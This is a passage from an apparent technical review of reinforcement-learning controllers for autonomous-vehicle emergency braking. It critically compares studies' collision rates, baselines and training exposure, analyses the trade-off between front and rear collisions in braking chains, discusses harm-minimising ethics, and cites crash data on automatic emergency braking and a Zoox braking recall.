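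*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) compares two driving policies in CARLA that use the same trained network, so differences in training experience cannot explain the results. One policy picks the action with the best average predicted result, and the other judges each action by a low quantile of its predicted results. The second, more cautious policy hit other cars more often but did better on every other measure. Its average impact with a car was less than half as severe, at 497 against 1,079 on the study's scale. The test covered general town driving, so it gives no collision rate for a braking lead vehicle. It does show that choosing actions by their bad outcomes can reduce the harm from collisions while increasing their number, which would look like a failure in a study that reports only collision rates.

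### Adaptive headway on recorded motorway traffic

Liu, Ma and Lai (2024), in *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*, changed a single part of a learned car-following policy, the safety term in its reward. Their baseline, from earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, penalises a time to collision below 4 s. Because that measure gives no warning at equal speeds, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a penalty for a headway below a threshold that changes with the situation,

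$$H_T=\frac{s}{v_L+\sqrt{2\,a_{\max}\,s}},$$

where $s$ is the gap, $v_L$ is the lead vehicle's speed and $a_{\max}$ is the ego vehicle's maximum deceleration, which they set to 3 m/s².

Five policies of each kind were trained on recordings from the I-80 motorway in California, part of the US NGSIM data collection, and then tested on 1,881 events, each 15 s long, from the German highD recordings. The baseline policies collided in an average of 15 events (0.8%) and the new ones in 8.5 (0.45%).

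The new penalty has the same blind spot as the old one. The ego vehicle's headway is $s/v$, where $v$ is its speed. Writing out the condition $s/v<H_T$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{(v-v_L)^2}{2s}>a_{\max}.$$

The left-hand side is the deceleration rate to avoid a crash. This rate is zero when the two speeds are equal, so the penalty doesn't apply then, however small the gap.

The new penalty also starts later in an emergency. In the earlier example with a 15 m gap, the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s, and the ego vehicle has to start braking within 0.6 s. If the ego vehicle does not react, the time to collision drops below 4 s after 0.44 s, while the new condition is met only after 1.0 s.

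Following distance in both versions depends mainly on another part of the reward, which favours the headways that human drivers keep and peaks at about 1.26 s. On the NGSIM data, Liu and colleagues report a headway of 1.24 s for the baseline and 1.21 s for the new version, which adds a comfort limit. The two policies therefore followed at nearly the same distance, a closer match than in most of these studies, but this leaves the cause of the lower collision count unclear.

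Chance may account for some of the difference between 0.8% and 0.45%, since telling those rates apart takes roughly 8,000 independent events per controller. Averaging over five policies helps, but all five face the same 1,881 events. The reported averages also include 8.5 and 43.25, which are possible for whole-number counts from four policies but not from five. If Liu and colleagues left one policy out, their reason could matter as much as the new penalty.

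The highD recordings contain no emergencies, and the drivers in them never collided. Both policies perform badly by that standard. The 1,881 events add up to less than eight hours of driving, so the baseline crashed about once every half hour and the new version about once every 55 minutes.

On the NGSIM data, Liu and colleagues also made the lead vehicle's speed vary more than in the recordings. When they widened the range of speeds by up to 50%, the new policies had no collisions, while the baseline's worst average was 2.4. With a 90% wider range, the baseline averaged between 1.0 and 47.2 collisions, and the new policies between 0.4 and 46.0. The difference between the best and worst results is far larger than the difference between the two rewards.

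None of this tests harsh braking. If the simulated ego vehicle also can't brake harder than 3 m/s², it could not avoid a collision in such a test. At 25 m/s, a headway of 1.24 s leaves a gap of 31 m, but a car braking at 3 m/s² behind a lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s² needs a gap of 65 m, even if it responds instantly.

Adding the comfort limit, which restricts how hard the ego vehicle may accelerate or brake in each situation, raised the average number of collisions on highD from 8.5 to 43.25. This is about a fivefold increase, though Liu and colleagues call it slight. They suggest that the limit may slow the response in emergencies. The same effect could influence any comparison in which one controller brakes more smoothly or weakly than the other.

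### Emergency stops in CARLA, and a strong result for IDM

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) included sudden braking in both training and testing. Its CARLA motorway has 15 to 25 surrounding vehicles with target speeds of 40 to 70 km/h. In each episode, either the lead vehicle stops without warning or a vehicle in the next lane cuts in. The risk-aware policy uses an ensemble of networks to predict danger and its own uncertainty, and training keeps a weighted sum of the two below a limit. During testing, the system also adds random noise to any action the ensemble rates as too dangerous.

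The design controls for exposure well, since every learned policy trained under the same conditions, with five random seeds each. Hu and colleagues report that their method outperformed the other learned methods, IDM and ten licensed drivers in a driving simulator. For the motorway test, they measure speed, acceleration and the success rate, which is the share of runs without a violation or failure. The success rate combines emergency stops with cut-ins, and the ego vehicle may change lanes, so a high rate does not show that it can stop behind a braking vehicle.

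The table shows collision rates from the SUMO tests on a road with two sets of traffic lights in heavy traffic. SMBPO and FNI-RL are existing learned methods that also predict danger.

| Controller | Collision rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no risk estimate | 26% | 11 points |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 21% | 9 points |
| SMBPO | 16% | 8 points |
| FNI-RL | 9% | 7 points |
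| Hu and colleagues' method | 3% | 4 points |
| IDM | 3% | 7 points |

If the standard deviations measure the spread between the five trained policies, the 23-point difference between SAC and the new method is more than four times its standard error. The 5-point difference between SAC and SAC with a multiplier is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. IDM's results also vary, even though it involves no training, so at least some of the variation comes from the test traffic.

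Using a risk estimate therefore greatly reduced collisions compared with a standard learned policy, but IDM collided no more often than the best risk-aware method. On a longer route with roundabouts and a motorway section, IDM collided in 32% of runs and ran red lights in 22%, while the new method's collision rate was 6%. IDM is a car-following formula with no rule for traffic lights or crossing vehicles, so these failures don't show how well it follows a braking car.

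The reward may also have put plain SAC at a disadvantage. On the CARLA motorway, a car earns about 3.3 points per time step at 60 km/h and loses only 1 point for a collision, although a crash also forfeits the 100 points for reaching the goal.

### How much depends on the baseline's settings

*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) shows how much such settings matter, using three versions of a policy with different penalties for colliding and for leaving the road. All three were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The tests start from traffic scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

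| Controller | Weight of each penalty | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, aggressive | 0.1 | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| PPO, normal | 0.5 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| PPO, cautious | 3.0 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| IDM | – | 2.1% | 96.4% |

With the lightest penalty, PPO collides about twice as often as IDM, and with the heaviest it does not collide at all. In these tests, the version with the heaviest penalty also completed the drive most often. None of the three PPO versions uses a model of risk. A study that compared a new risk-aware policy with the lightest-penalty version could therefore report a large improvement that an ordinary policy would have matched after one change to its reward.

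Risk-aware policies sometimes collide less. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) compares three learning algorithms, with and without a penalty for a short time to collision, as an automated vehicle tries to join a line of others. Most collision rates were lower with the penalty, and PPO's stayed below 1% at every traffic level. But DQN and DDQN with the penalty succeeded in fewer than 90% of attempts in four of the heavier traffic settings, and failures this large did not occur without it. They happened mainly because the vehicle joined in the wrong place or never finished joining, and a policy that abandons the task avoids some collisions by not attempting the dangerous part.

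Some newer work compares one safe method with another. The baselines in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* include a policy with built-in safe-distance logic and another with a Lagrange multiplier. Its simulated traffic includes vehicles that behave adversarially with a set probability, so the test is harder than one in ordinary traffic. Beating such baselines would show which safety method works better, but not how much a risk estimate adds to a standard policy.

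*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the cleanest comparison with a rule-based method because it changes only the safety layer. The Gipps model, a conventional car-following formula, drives the ego vehicle in both versions. When danger arises, the rule-based RSS overrides it in one version and a learned layer overrides it in the other. Both layers can only brake. The surrounding drivers are aggressive, and some cut in suddenly and then brake hard.

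The ego vehicle had 8.5 collisions per 1,000 km with RSS and 7.5 with the learned layer, about 12% fewer. It also braked at 2.3 m/s² or harder 37% less often with the learned layer, so the improvement did not come from more frequent hard braking. Detecting this difference in collision rates with the significance and power used above would take about 126,000 km of driving, or roughly 1,000 collisions, with each version. The measured rate stabilized after 15,000 simulations, but that alone does not establish that the difference is real.

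The difference is equivalent to 3.2 collisions per million kilometres of ordinary traffic. Some of the improvement came from avoiding collisions with vehicles behind the ego vehicle, a danger that *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) also examines. Neither layer prevented every collision. Both rates probably include some unavoidable crashes, because a cut-in followed immediately by hard braking may leave too little room for any controller.

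### Training on dangerous traffic as a rival explanation

A risk-aware policy often trains in traffic that its designers have made more dangerous. Experience alone could then explain why it collides less.

Rana and Malhi (2021), in *Building Safer Autonomous Agents by Leveraging Risky Driving Behavior Knowledge*, tested the effect of training among risky drivers on a policy that does not estimate risk. They trained two copies of the same DQN network in highway-env, one in regular traffic and the other among vehicles whose acceleration and steering varied at random, in ways that broke the simulator's normal safety rules. They repeated this for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts, U-turns and overtaking on two-way roads, with traffic up to three times as dense as the default. Both copies in each pair trained and drove at the same traffic density, so the only intended difference was the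 behaviour of the other vehicles.

They then tested both copies in regular and risky traffic, using 100 samples. The copy with risky training earned a higher average reward in all five tasks, and its relative advantage grew with traffic density. Rana and Malhi conclude that it was better at avoiding collisions. However, they measured reward, and they attribute low rewards to slow progress as well as to collisions. They give no collision rates, and none of the five tasks tests hard braking by a lead vehicle.

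The average over both kinds of traffic also doesn't show where the copy with risky training did better. Part of the test used the same kind of traffic this copy was trained in. Its whole advantage could come from that part, and it might be slightly worse in regular traffic. Separate averages for the two kinds of traffic would show whether this is the case.

Even so, the experiment makes exposure during training a plausible explanation for gains that other researchers credit to risk estimates. Greenberg and colleagues' results also support this explanation. Their standard CVaR policy had the same objective as CeSoR but did worse than an ordinary policy, so the objective did not help without changes to how the policy learned, and one of those changes was more frequent emergency braking during training. Hu and colleagues' SUMO results count against the explanation, because their learned policies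 trained in the same traffic and still differed widely.

Some policies combine the two remedies from the start. In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021) trained a policy behind a lead vehicle with artificially generated speed changes. The reward accounts for the minimum deceleration needed to avoid a collision and aims for a gap of 1.5 s. According to Liu and colleagues' description of this work, the policy had no crashes in extreme situations. The danger estimate in the reward, the gap or the varied training could explain this result.

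Separating the effect of risk-awareness from that of exposure to emergency stops requires training an ordinary and a risk-aware policy in ordinary traffic, and another of each with frequent emergency stops. Suppose the ordinary policy trained in ordinary traffic crashes in 30% of emergency-stop tests, and the risk-aware policy trained with frequent emergency stops crashes in 15%. If the ordinary policy trained with frequent emergency stops crashes in 16%, exposure alone accounts for almost all of the improvement. If it crashes in 28%, exposure alone does little, and most of the improvement requires the risk estimate. Testing the risk-aware policy trained in ordinary traffic would show whether the risk estimate also helps without the added exposure.

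The test emergencies should also differ from the training ones, for instance in gap and deceleration. All four policies, and a tuned IDM if the researchers include one, need the same braking limit and response time.

Only the first four comparisons in the table and the safeguard study include a vehicle that brakes hard in front of the ego vehicle. The collision rates quoted for Hu and colleagues come from their SUMO tests, which had no scripted emergency stops.

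| Study | Scenario | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candela and colleagues | Simulated driving, with sudden harsh braking | Probably the same algorithms without the risk model; also IDM | Average collision rate 15% lower; more robust to harsh braking; safer and faster than IDM |
| Fu and colleagues, as described in *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* | Lead vehicle brakes suddenly or changes lanes | Not named in the description | 15% fewer collisions |
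| Greenberg and colleagues | Emergency stop in about 1 episode in 25 | Ordinary policy; standard CVaR policy | Cost over the worst 1% of episodes 28% lower; longer following distance |
| Hu and colleagues | CARLA motorway with emergency stops or cut-ins; SUMO roads | SAC, three safe-learning methods, IDM, human drivers | On one SUMO road, 3% collisions against 26% for SAC and 3% for IDM |
| *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* | Cut-ins, some followed by hard braking | RSS layer on the same controller | 7.5 collisions per 1,000 km against 8.5 |
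| Liu and colleagues | 1,881 everyday motorway events | Same algorithm with a time-to-collision penalty | 8.5 collisions against 15 |
| *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* | Town driving in CARLA | Same network, choosing by average result | More collisions with cars, at less than half the impact |
| *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* | Joining a line of vehicles | Same algorithms without the risk penalty | Mostly fewer collisions, but more failed attempts with two algorithms |
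| *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* | Scenes from recorded traffic | PPO with lighter penalties; IDM | 0.0% collisions with heavy penalties, 4.4% with light ones, 2.1% for IDM |
| Rana and Malhi | Five tasks in highway-env | Same network trained in regular traffic | Higher average reward after risky training |

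## When a vehicle is close behind

Hard braking keeps the ego vehicle away from the vehicle ahead, but it also gives the vehicle behind less room to stop. If that vehicle is a heavy lorry with weaker brakes, an ego vehicle that brakes as hard as it can may avoid the front collision but be hit from behind.

In a longer line of traffic, the delays add up. If each driver starts to brake one second after the vehicle directly ahead, the fifth vehicle starts four seconds after the first. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) notes that the first follower may stop in time, but that the growing delay makes collisions further back much more likely.

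### The room ahead and the room behind

Suppose three vehicles travel at 25 m/s. The ego vehicle is 20 m behind the lead vehicle, and a lorry is 35 m behind the ego vehicle. The lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle responds after 0.5 s. The lorry driver responds one second after that, and the lorry can brake at only 6 m/s². To avoid both collisions, the ego vehicle's deceleration $d_E$ has to satisfy

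$$v\,t_R+\frac{v^2}{2d_R}-g_R\;\le\; v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2d_E}\;\le\; g+\frac{v^2}{2d_L}.$$

Here $g$ and $g_R$ are the gaps ahead and behind, $d_L$ and $d_R$ are the decelerations of the lead vehicle and the lorry, and $\tau$ is the ego vehicle's response time. The lorry starts to brake $t_R = 1.5$ s after the lead vehicle does. The middle term is the ego vehicle's stopping distance, which must be at most 59.1 m to avoid hitting the lead vehicle and at least 54.6 m to avoid being hit by the lorry. The ego vehicle must therefore brake at between 6.7 and 7.4 m/s².

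| Ego vehicle's deceleration | Lead vehicle | Lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | Ego vehicle hits it at 8 m/s | Stops in time |
| 7 m/s² | 1.9 m to spare | 2.6 m to spare |
| 8 m/s² | 7.5 m to spare | Hits the ego vehicle at 6 m/s |

Braking harder leaves more room in front and less behind, but the total stays the same. In this example, the two gaps must add up to at least 50.5 m, and they add up to 55 m. If the lorry were 30 m behind instead of 35 m, no deceleration would prevent both collisions.

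Braking earlier creates room, because the lorry driver reacts to the ego vehicle's braking. If the ego vehicle starts braking 0.2 s sooner, so does the lorry, and the total gap needed falls by 5 m. The ego vehicle can also vary its braking, for instance by braking firmly at first to alert the driver behind, then easing off to use the room ahead.

### A learned controller that responds to both neighbours

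In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained a policy to do this in the three-vehicle scenario described earlier, with 16 m gaps and a lead vehicle that brakes at 3 m/s². The policy receives the distances, speeds and accelerations of the vehicles ahead and behind. It earns 15 points for every time step without a collision and loses 3,000 points for a collision in front or behind. A run without a collision earns 22,500 points no matter how close the vehicles get to each other.

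The conventional controller used for comparison brakes at 7.5 m/s² once the time to collision with the vehicle ahead falls below 1.4 s. The follower uses the same rule, but a heavy follower can brake at only 6 m/s². With the conventional controller, the ego vehicle avoided the lead vehicle, but both heavy and light followers hit the ego vehicle. The learned policy avoided both collisions. In another test with several vehicles in the middle, the conventional controller caused a pile-up and the learned policy did not.

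The stopping-distance formulas explain the conventional controller's failure. It waits about 2.2 s before braking, and then brakes so hard that it would stop about 25 m behind the lead vehicle, leaving most of the room ahead unused. The heavy follower starts braking 1.1 s later and hits the controlled vehicle at a speed difference of about 10 m/s.

The learned policy instead brakes sharply and early, which triggers the follower's emergency braking sooner. In the run with the heavy follower, it even accelerates slightly near the end to leave more room behind. The early braking works because the follower waits until the time to collision falls to 1.4 s before it reacts. At these speeds and gaps, that takes 1.1 s if the ego vehicle brakes at 7.5 m/s² and 2.2 s if it brakes at 3 m/s². A human driver who sees brake lights may respond differently, and a distracted one may not respond at all.

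The same researchers extended the work in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025). They raised the lead vehicle's braking in training to about 7.5 m/s² and added cut-ins. They also gave the policy a reason to keep its distance from both neighbours. Without a collision, the reward per step is

$$r = C-\left(\frac{f_1}{A}+\frac{f_2}{B}\right),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are essentially the distances ahead and behind beyond a set minimum, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are weights, and $C$ is a constant. For a fixed total distance, the reward is highest when $A/B=\sqrt{f_1/f_2}$, so equal weights favour a position midway between the neighbours. The paper's own solution turns this ratio upside down, which matters only if the weights differ.

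In one cut-in test, a lorry moved in behind the ego vehicle just as the lead vehicle began to brake. The policy accelerated towards the braking vehicle before slowing down, and it avoided colliding with either vehicle. An engineer reviewing such a policy would want to know how it behaves when its estimate of the lead vehicle's braking is wrong.

### What the 99% measures

In the main test, the researchers varied the braking of the lead vehicle and the follower separately, using 20 values for each between 0 and 7.5 m/s². They ran each of the 400 combinations 100 times, for 40,000 runs in all. A gap of less than 2 m counted as a collision. The learned controller avoided a collision in 99% of cases and the conventional one in 36.77%.

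Of the 40,000 runs, these percentages include only those from combinations that leave enough room for the ego vehicle, assuming the lead vehicle and the follower start braking at the same moment. This sensibly excludes hopeless cases. At least 210 of the 400 combinations should qualify, since the follower brakes at least as hard as the lead vehicle in that many. However, an average of 99% over 210 combinations could still include two in which the ego vehicle always crashes.

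The baseline is weak even without a vehicle behind. At 25 m/s with a gap of 16 m, its 1.4 s rule brakes too late to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes harder than about 4.9 m/s². Applying the same brakes after half a second would prevent a collision even if the lead vehicle braked at 7.5 m/s². The study describes the baseline as cruise control combined with emergency braking, but its published algorithm contains only the emergency rule. Much of the difference between 36.77% and 99% may therefore come from responding earlier, which needs neither learning nor a view to the rear. A more informative baseline would respond equally early and calculate its deceleration from the gaps ahead and behind.

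The lead vehicle's deceleration varied narrowly around 7.5 m/s² in training, and it brakes more gently than that in most of the grid. Success in those cases is some evidence that the policy can adapt, though milder braking by the lead vehicle also leaves more room. The grid does not vary the speed or the starting gaps, and its followers use the same 1.4 s rule as those in training.

The result is also weak evidence about risk-awareness. The 2024 policy's reward penalises crashes but includes no estimate of danger. The 2025 policy's reward penalises closeness regardless of speed, which is at most a very crude estimate of danger, and the policy does not predict collisions. The two studies support including the vehicle behind in a controller's observations and in the penalties used to train it.

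### An earlier safeguard that braked less often

A safety layer has the same problem if it reacts only to the vehicle ahead. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared an RSS-based layer of this kind with a learned one. At 27 m/s, the study's RSS distance is about 28 m. If another car cuts in closer than that at the same speed, the RSS layer brakes at its full 4 m/s², even if the other car then keeps a steady speed.

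Every 0.75 s, the learned layer simulates possible futures up to nine seconds ahead, first under the ego vehicle's ordinary driving policy, to see what would happen if it does not intervene, and then with other actions. It intervenes only if another action is clearly safer and the gap is below the RSS distance. A rear collision ends a simulated future just as a front collision does, so the simulations account for the danger of braking too hard.

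When both layers could only brake, the learned layer had a slightly lower collision rate than the other (7.5 per 1,000 km compared with 8.5) and braked hard less often (58.3 times per 1,000 km compared with 92.6). The evidence that hard braking was less frequent is much stronger than the evidence that collisions were, because the hard-braking rates are based on 420 and 666 events and the collision rates on only 54 and 61.

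If the next lane has room, a vehicle can change lanes instead of braking hard and risking a collision from behind. In a second comparison, both the learned layer and a different rule-based layer could steer as well as brake. Over about 7,200 km each, the learned layer had 43 collisions and 28 hard brakes, while the rule-based layer had 66 collisions and 687 hard brakes. The learned layer changed lanes about 340 times, and the rule-based layer only six times.

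### Reducing the total harm to three vehicles

When no deceleration can prevent both the front and rear collisions, the controller has to choose between them. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) trained the middle (ego) vehicle to minimise the total harm to all three vehicles. The vehicles exchange their speeds, braking abilities and delays by radio. The lead vehicle brakes fully, the ego vehicle can respond after 0.5 s, and the rear vehicle brakes fully after 0.8 s.

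For a collision at a speed difference $\Delta v$, the harm to the ego vehicle is

$$H_{\text{ego}}=\frac{m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{ego}}+m_{\text{other}}}\,\Delta v^2,$$

where $m$ is mass. The other vehicle bears the rest, so the lighter vehicle suffers more. The two shares always add up to $\Delta v^2$, which means that the masses affect who is harmed but not the total from that collision.

The controller combines a learned policy with a formula from earlier work by Sidorenko and Thunberg. When an emergency message arrives, the controller works in three steps.

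1. It calculates the constant deceleration that would cause the least total harm.
2. It simulates the learned policy's braking and adds up the harm from any collisions.
3. It uses the learned policy if the predicted harm is no greater than the formula's, and otherwise uses the constant deceleration.

Unlike the formula, the learned policy can vary its braking over time. Its reward also includes a risk term based on the time to collision and the distance to both neighbouring vehicles, so it counts as risk-aware. The study did not test the policy without that term.

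In 10,000 random scenarios, the vehicles drove at 18 to 22 m/s with gaps of only 5 to 10 m. The ego vehicle could brake at up to 7 m/s² and the other two at 6 m/s². The researchers trained the policy with both SAC and PPO.

| Strategy | Collision rate | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Combined controller with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
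| Combined controller with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

The collision rate was near 60%, but most of these collisions were unavoidable. Stopping distances calculated from the published settings imply that no braking by the ego vehicle could have prevented a collision in close to two-thirds of the scenarios. Either the rear vehicle needed more distance to stop than the lead vehicle left it, or the ego vehicle was going too fast to stop behind the lead vehicle. The reported rates are slightly below this minimum collision rate, so the simulation probably differed from the published settings. All four strategies were tested on the same scenarios, so their ranking may still hold.

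In another test, a policy taken from an early stage of training collided less often than the constant deceleration (74.7% against 85.3%) but caused more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9), which shows why Wang and colleagues measured both. Combining the policy with the constant deceleration reduced both collisions and harm. But the protection depends on accurate radio messages. If the rear vehicle's brakes are weaker than it reports, both harm predictions are wrong.

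### Whose safety comes first

Minimising total harm can make things worse for the ego vehicle's own occupants. Suppose a 1.5-tonne car is between another 1.5-tonne car and a 13.5-tonne lorry, and it has two options. It can brake gently and hit the car ahead at 8 m/s, or brake harder and let the lorry hit it at 7 m/s. The formula gives these results:

| Option | Total harm | Harm to the ego vehicle |
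|---|---|---|
| Hit the car ahead at 8 m/s | 64 | 32 |
| Be hit by the lorry at 7 m/s | 49 | 44 |

A controller that minimises total harm picks the lorry. A controller that protects its occupants first picks the car ahead.

Wang and colleagues treat reducing overall harm as the ethical goal and call full braking by every vehicle the "non-ethical" strategy. In doing so, they assume that a car should not put its own occupants first, which is disputed. One argument for putting occupants first is that they have entrusted their safety to the car and may refuse to travel in one that would sacrifice them. The opposing argument is that the people in the other vehicles have an equal claim to safety and had no say in how the car was programmed.

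Rules such as Germany's make each driver responsible for leaving enough room to stop behind the vehicle ahead. If a car brakes less hard to help a tailgater and then hits the vehicle in front, it has shifted the harm from someone who followed too closely to someone who did not. The choice is also harder because the car can measure the gap ahead but usually has to guess how hard the vehicle behind can brake.

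The conflict arises only when a collision is unavoidable or when the controller is unsure whether it can avoid one. In the first worked example, braking at 7 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² protects everyone, including the ego vehicle's occupants, who would otherwise be hit from behind. A designer could therefore let the controller brake more gently to protect the vehicle behind when there is spare room ahead, but never when this would risk a front collision. When a collision is unavoidable, this rule would sometimes cause more total harm.

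### Needless braking

Data from real crashes suggest that automatic braking moves some of the danger to the rear. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crash rates in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014 for cars with and without these systems.

| System | Hitting the vehicle ahead | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
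| Warning only | 27% lower | 13% lower |
| Low-speed automatic braking | 43% lower | 12% lower |
| Warning and automatic braking at higher speeds | 50% lower | 20% higher |

If a car without these systems is as likely to hit the vehicle ahead as to be hit from behind, then for every 100 crashes of each kind, the third system would reduce the first to 50 and increase the second to 120, a net reduction of 15%. Justified hard braking can surprise the driver behind, so the increase in crashes from behind need not come from false alarms. The other two systems did not show this increase, so helping drivers avoid front collisions does not inevitably cause it.

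Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, provides a clearer case of needless braking. NHTSA opened an investigation into two crashes that followed unexpected sudden braking (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2024). Both crashes injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal (2025). Zoox later recalled the software in 258 vehicles, after updating it. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), the vehicle might brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crossing. Detecting a vehicle behind therefore does not help if the controller responds by braking.

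Two crashes do not show how often the vehicles braked without cause. NHTSA also collected data from Zoox on hard-braking events, identified by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. These thresholds don't establish whether the braking was necessary, so someone still has to judge each event. The hard-brake counts in the 2020 safeguard study have the same limitation, and they come from deliberately aggressive traffic.

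The acceptable rate of needless hard braking depends on how often it leads to a crash. Suppose triggering the brakes earlier prevents two front collisions per million kilometres, and one needless hard brake in 500 causes a collision from behind. One needless hard brake every 1,000 km would then cause as many collisions as the earlier trigger prevents. In dense traffic, where perhaps one in 50 causes a collision, one every 10,000 km would be enough to cancel the benefit.

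The danger from behind should fall as more following vehicles brake automatically. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a study of 98 million vehicles in which automatic emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by about half. Red-light cameras make some drivers stop abruptly, but the spread of automatic braking will reduce the resulting rear-end crashes, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025). Motorcycles rarely have such systems, so their riders would benefit less when the vehicle ahead brakes without cause.
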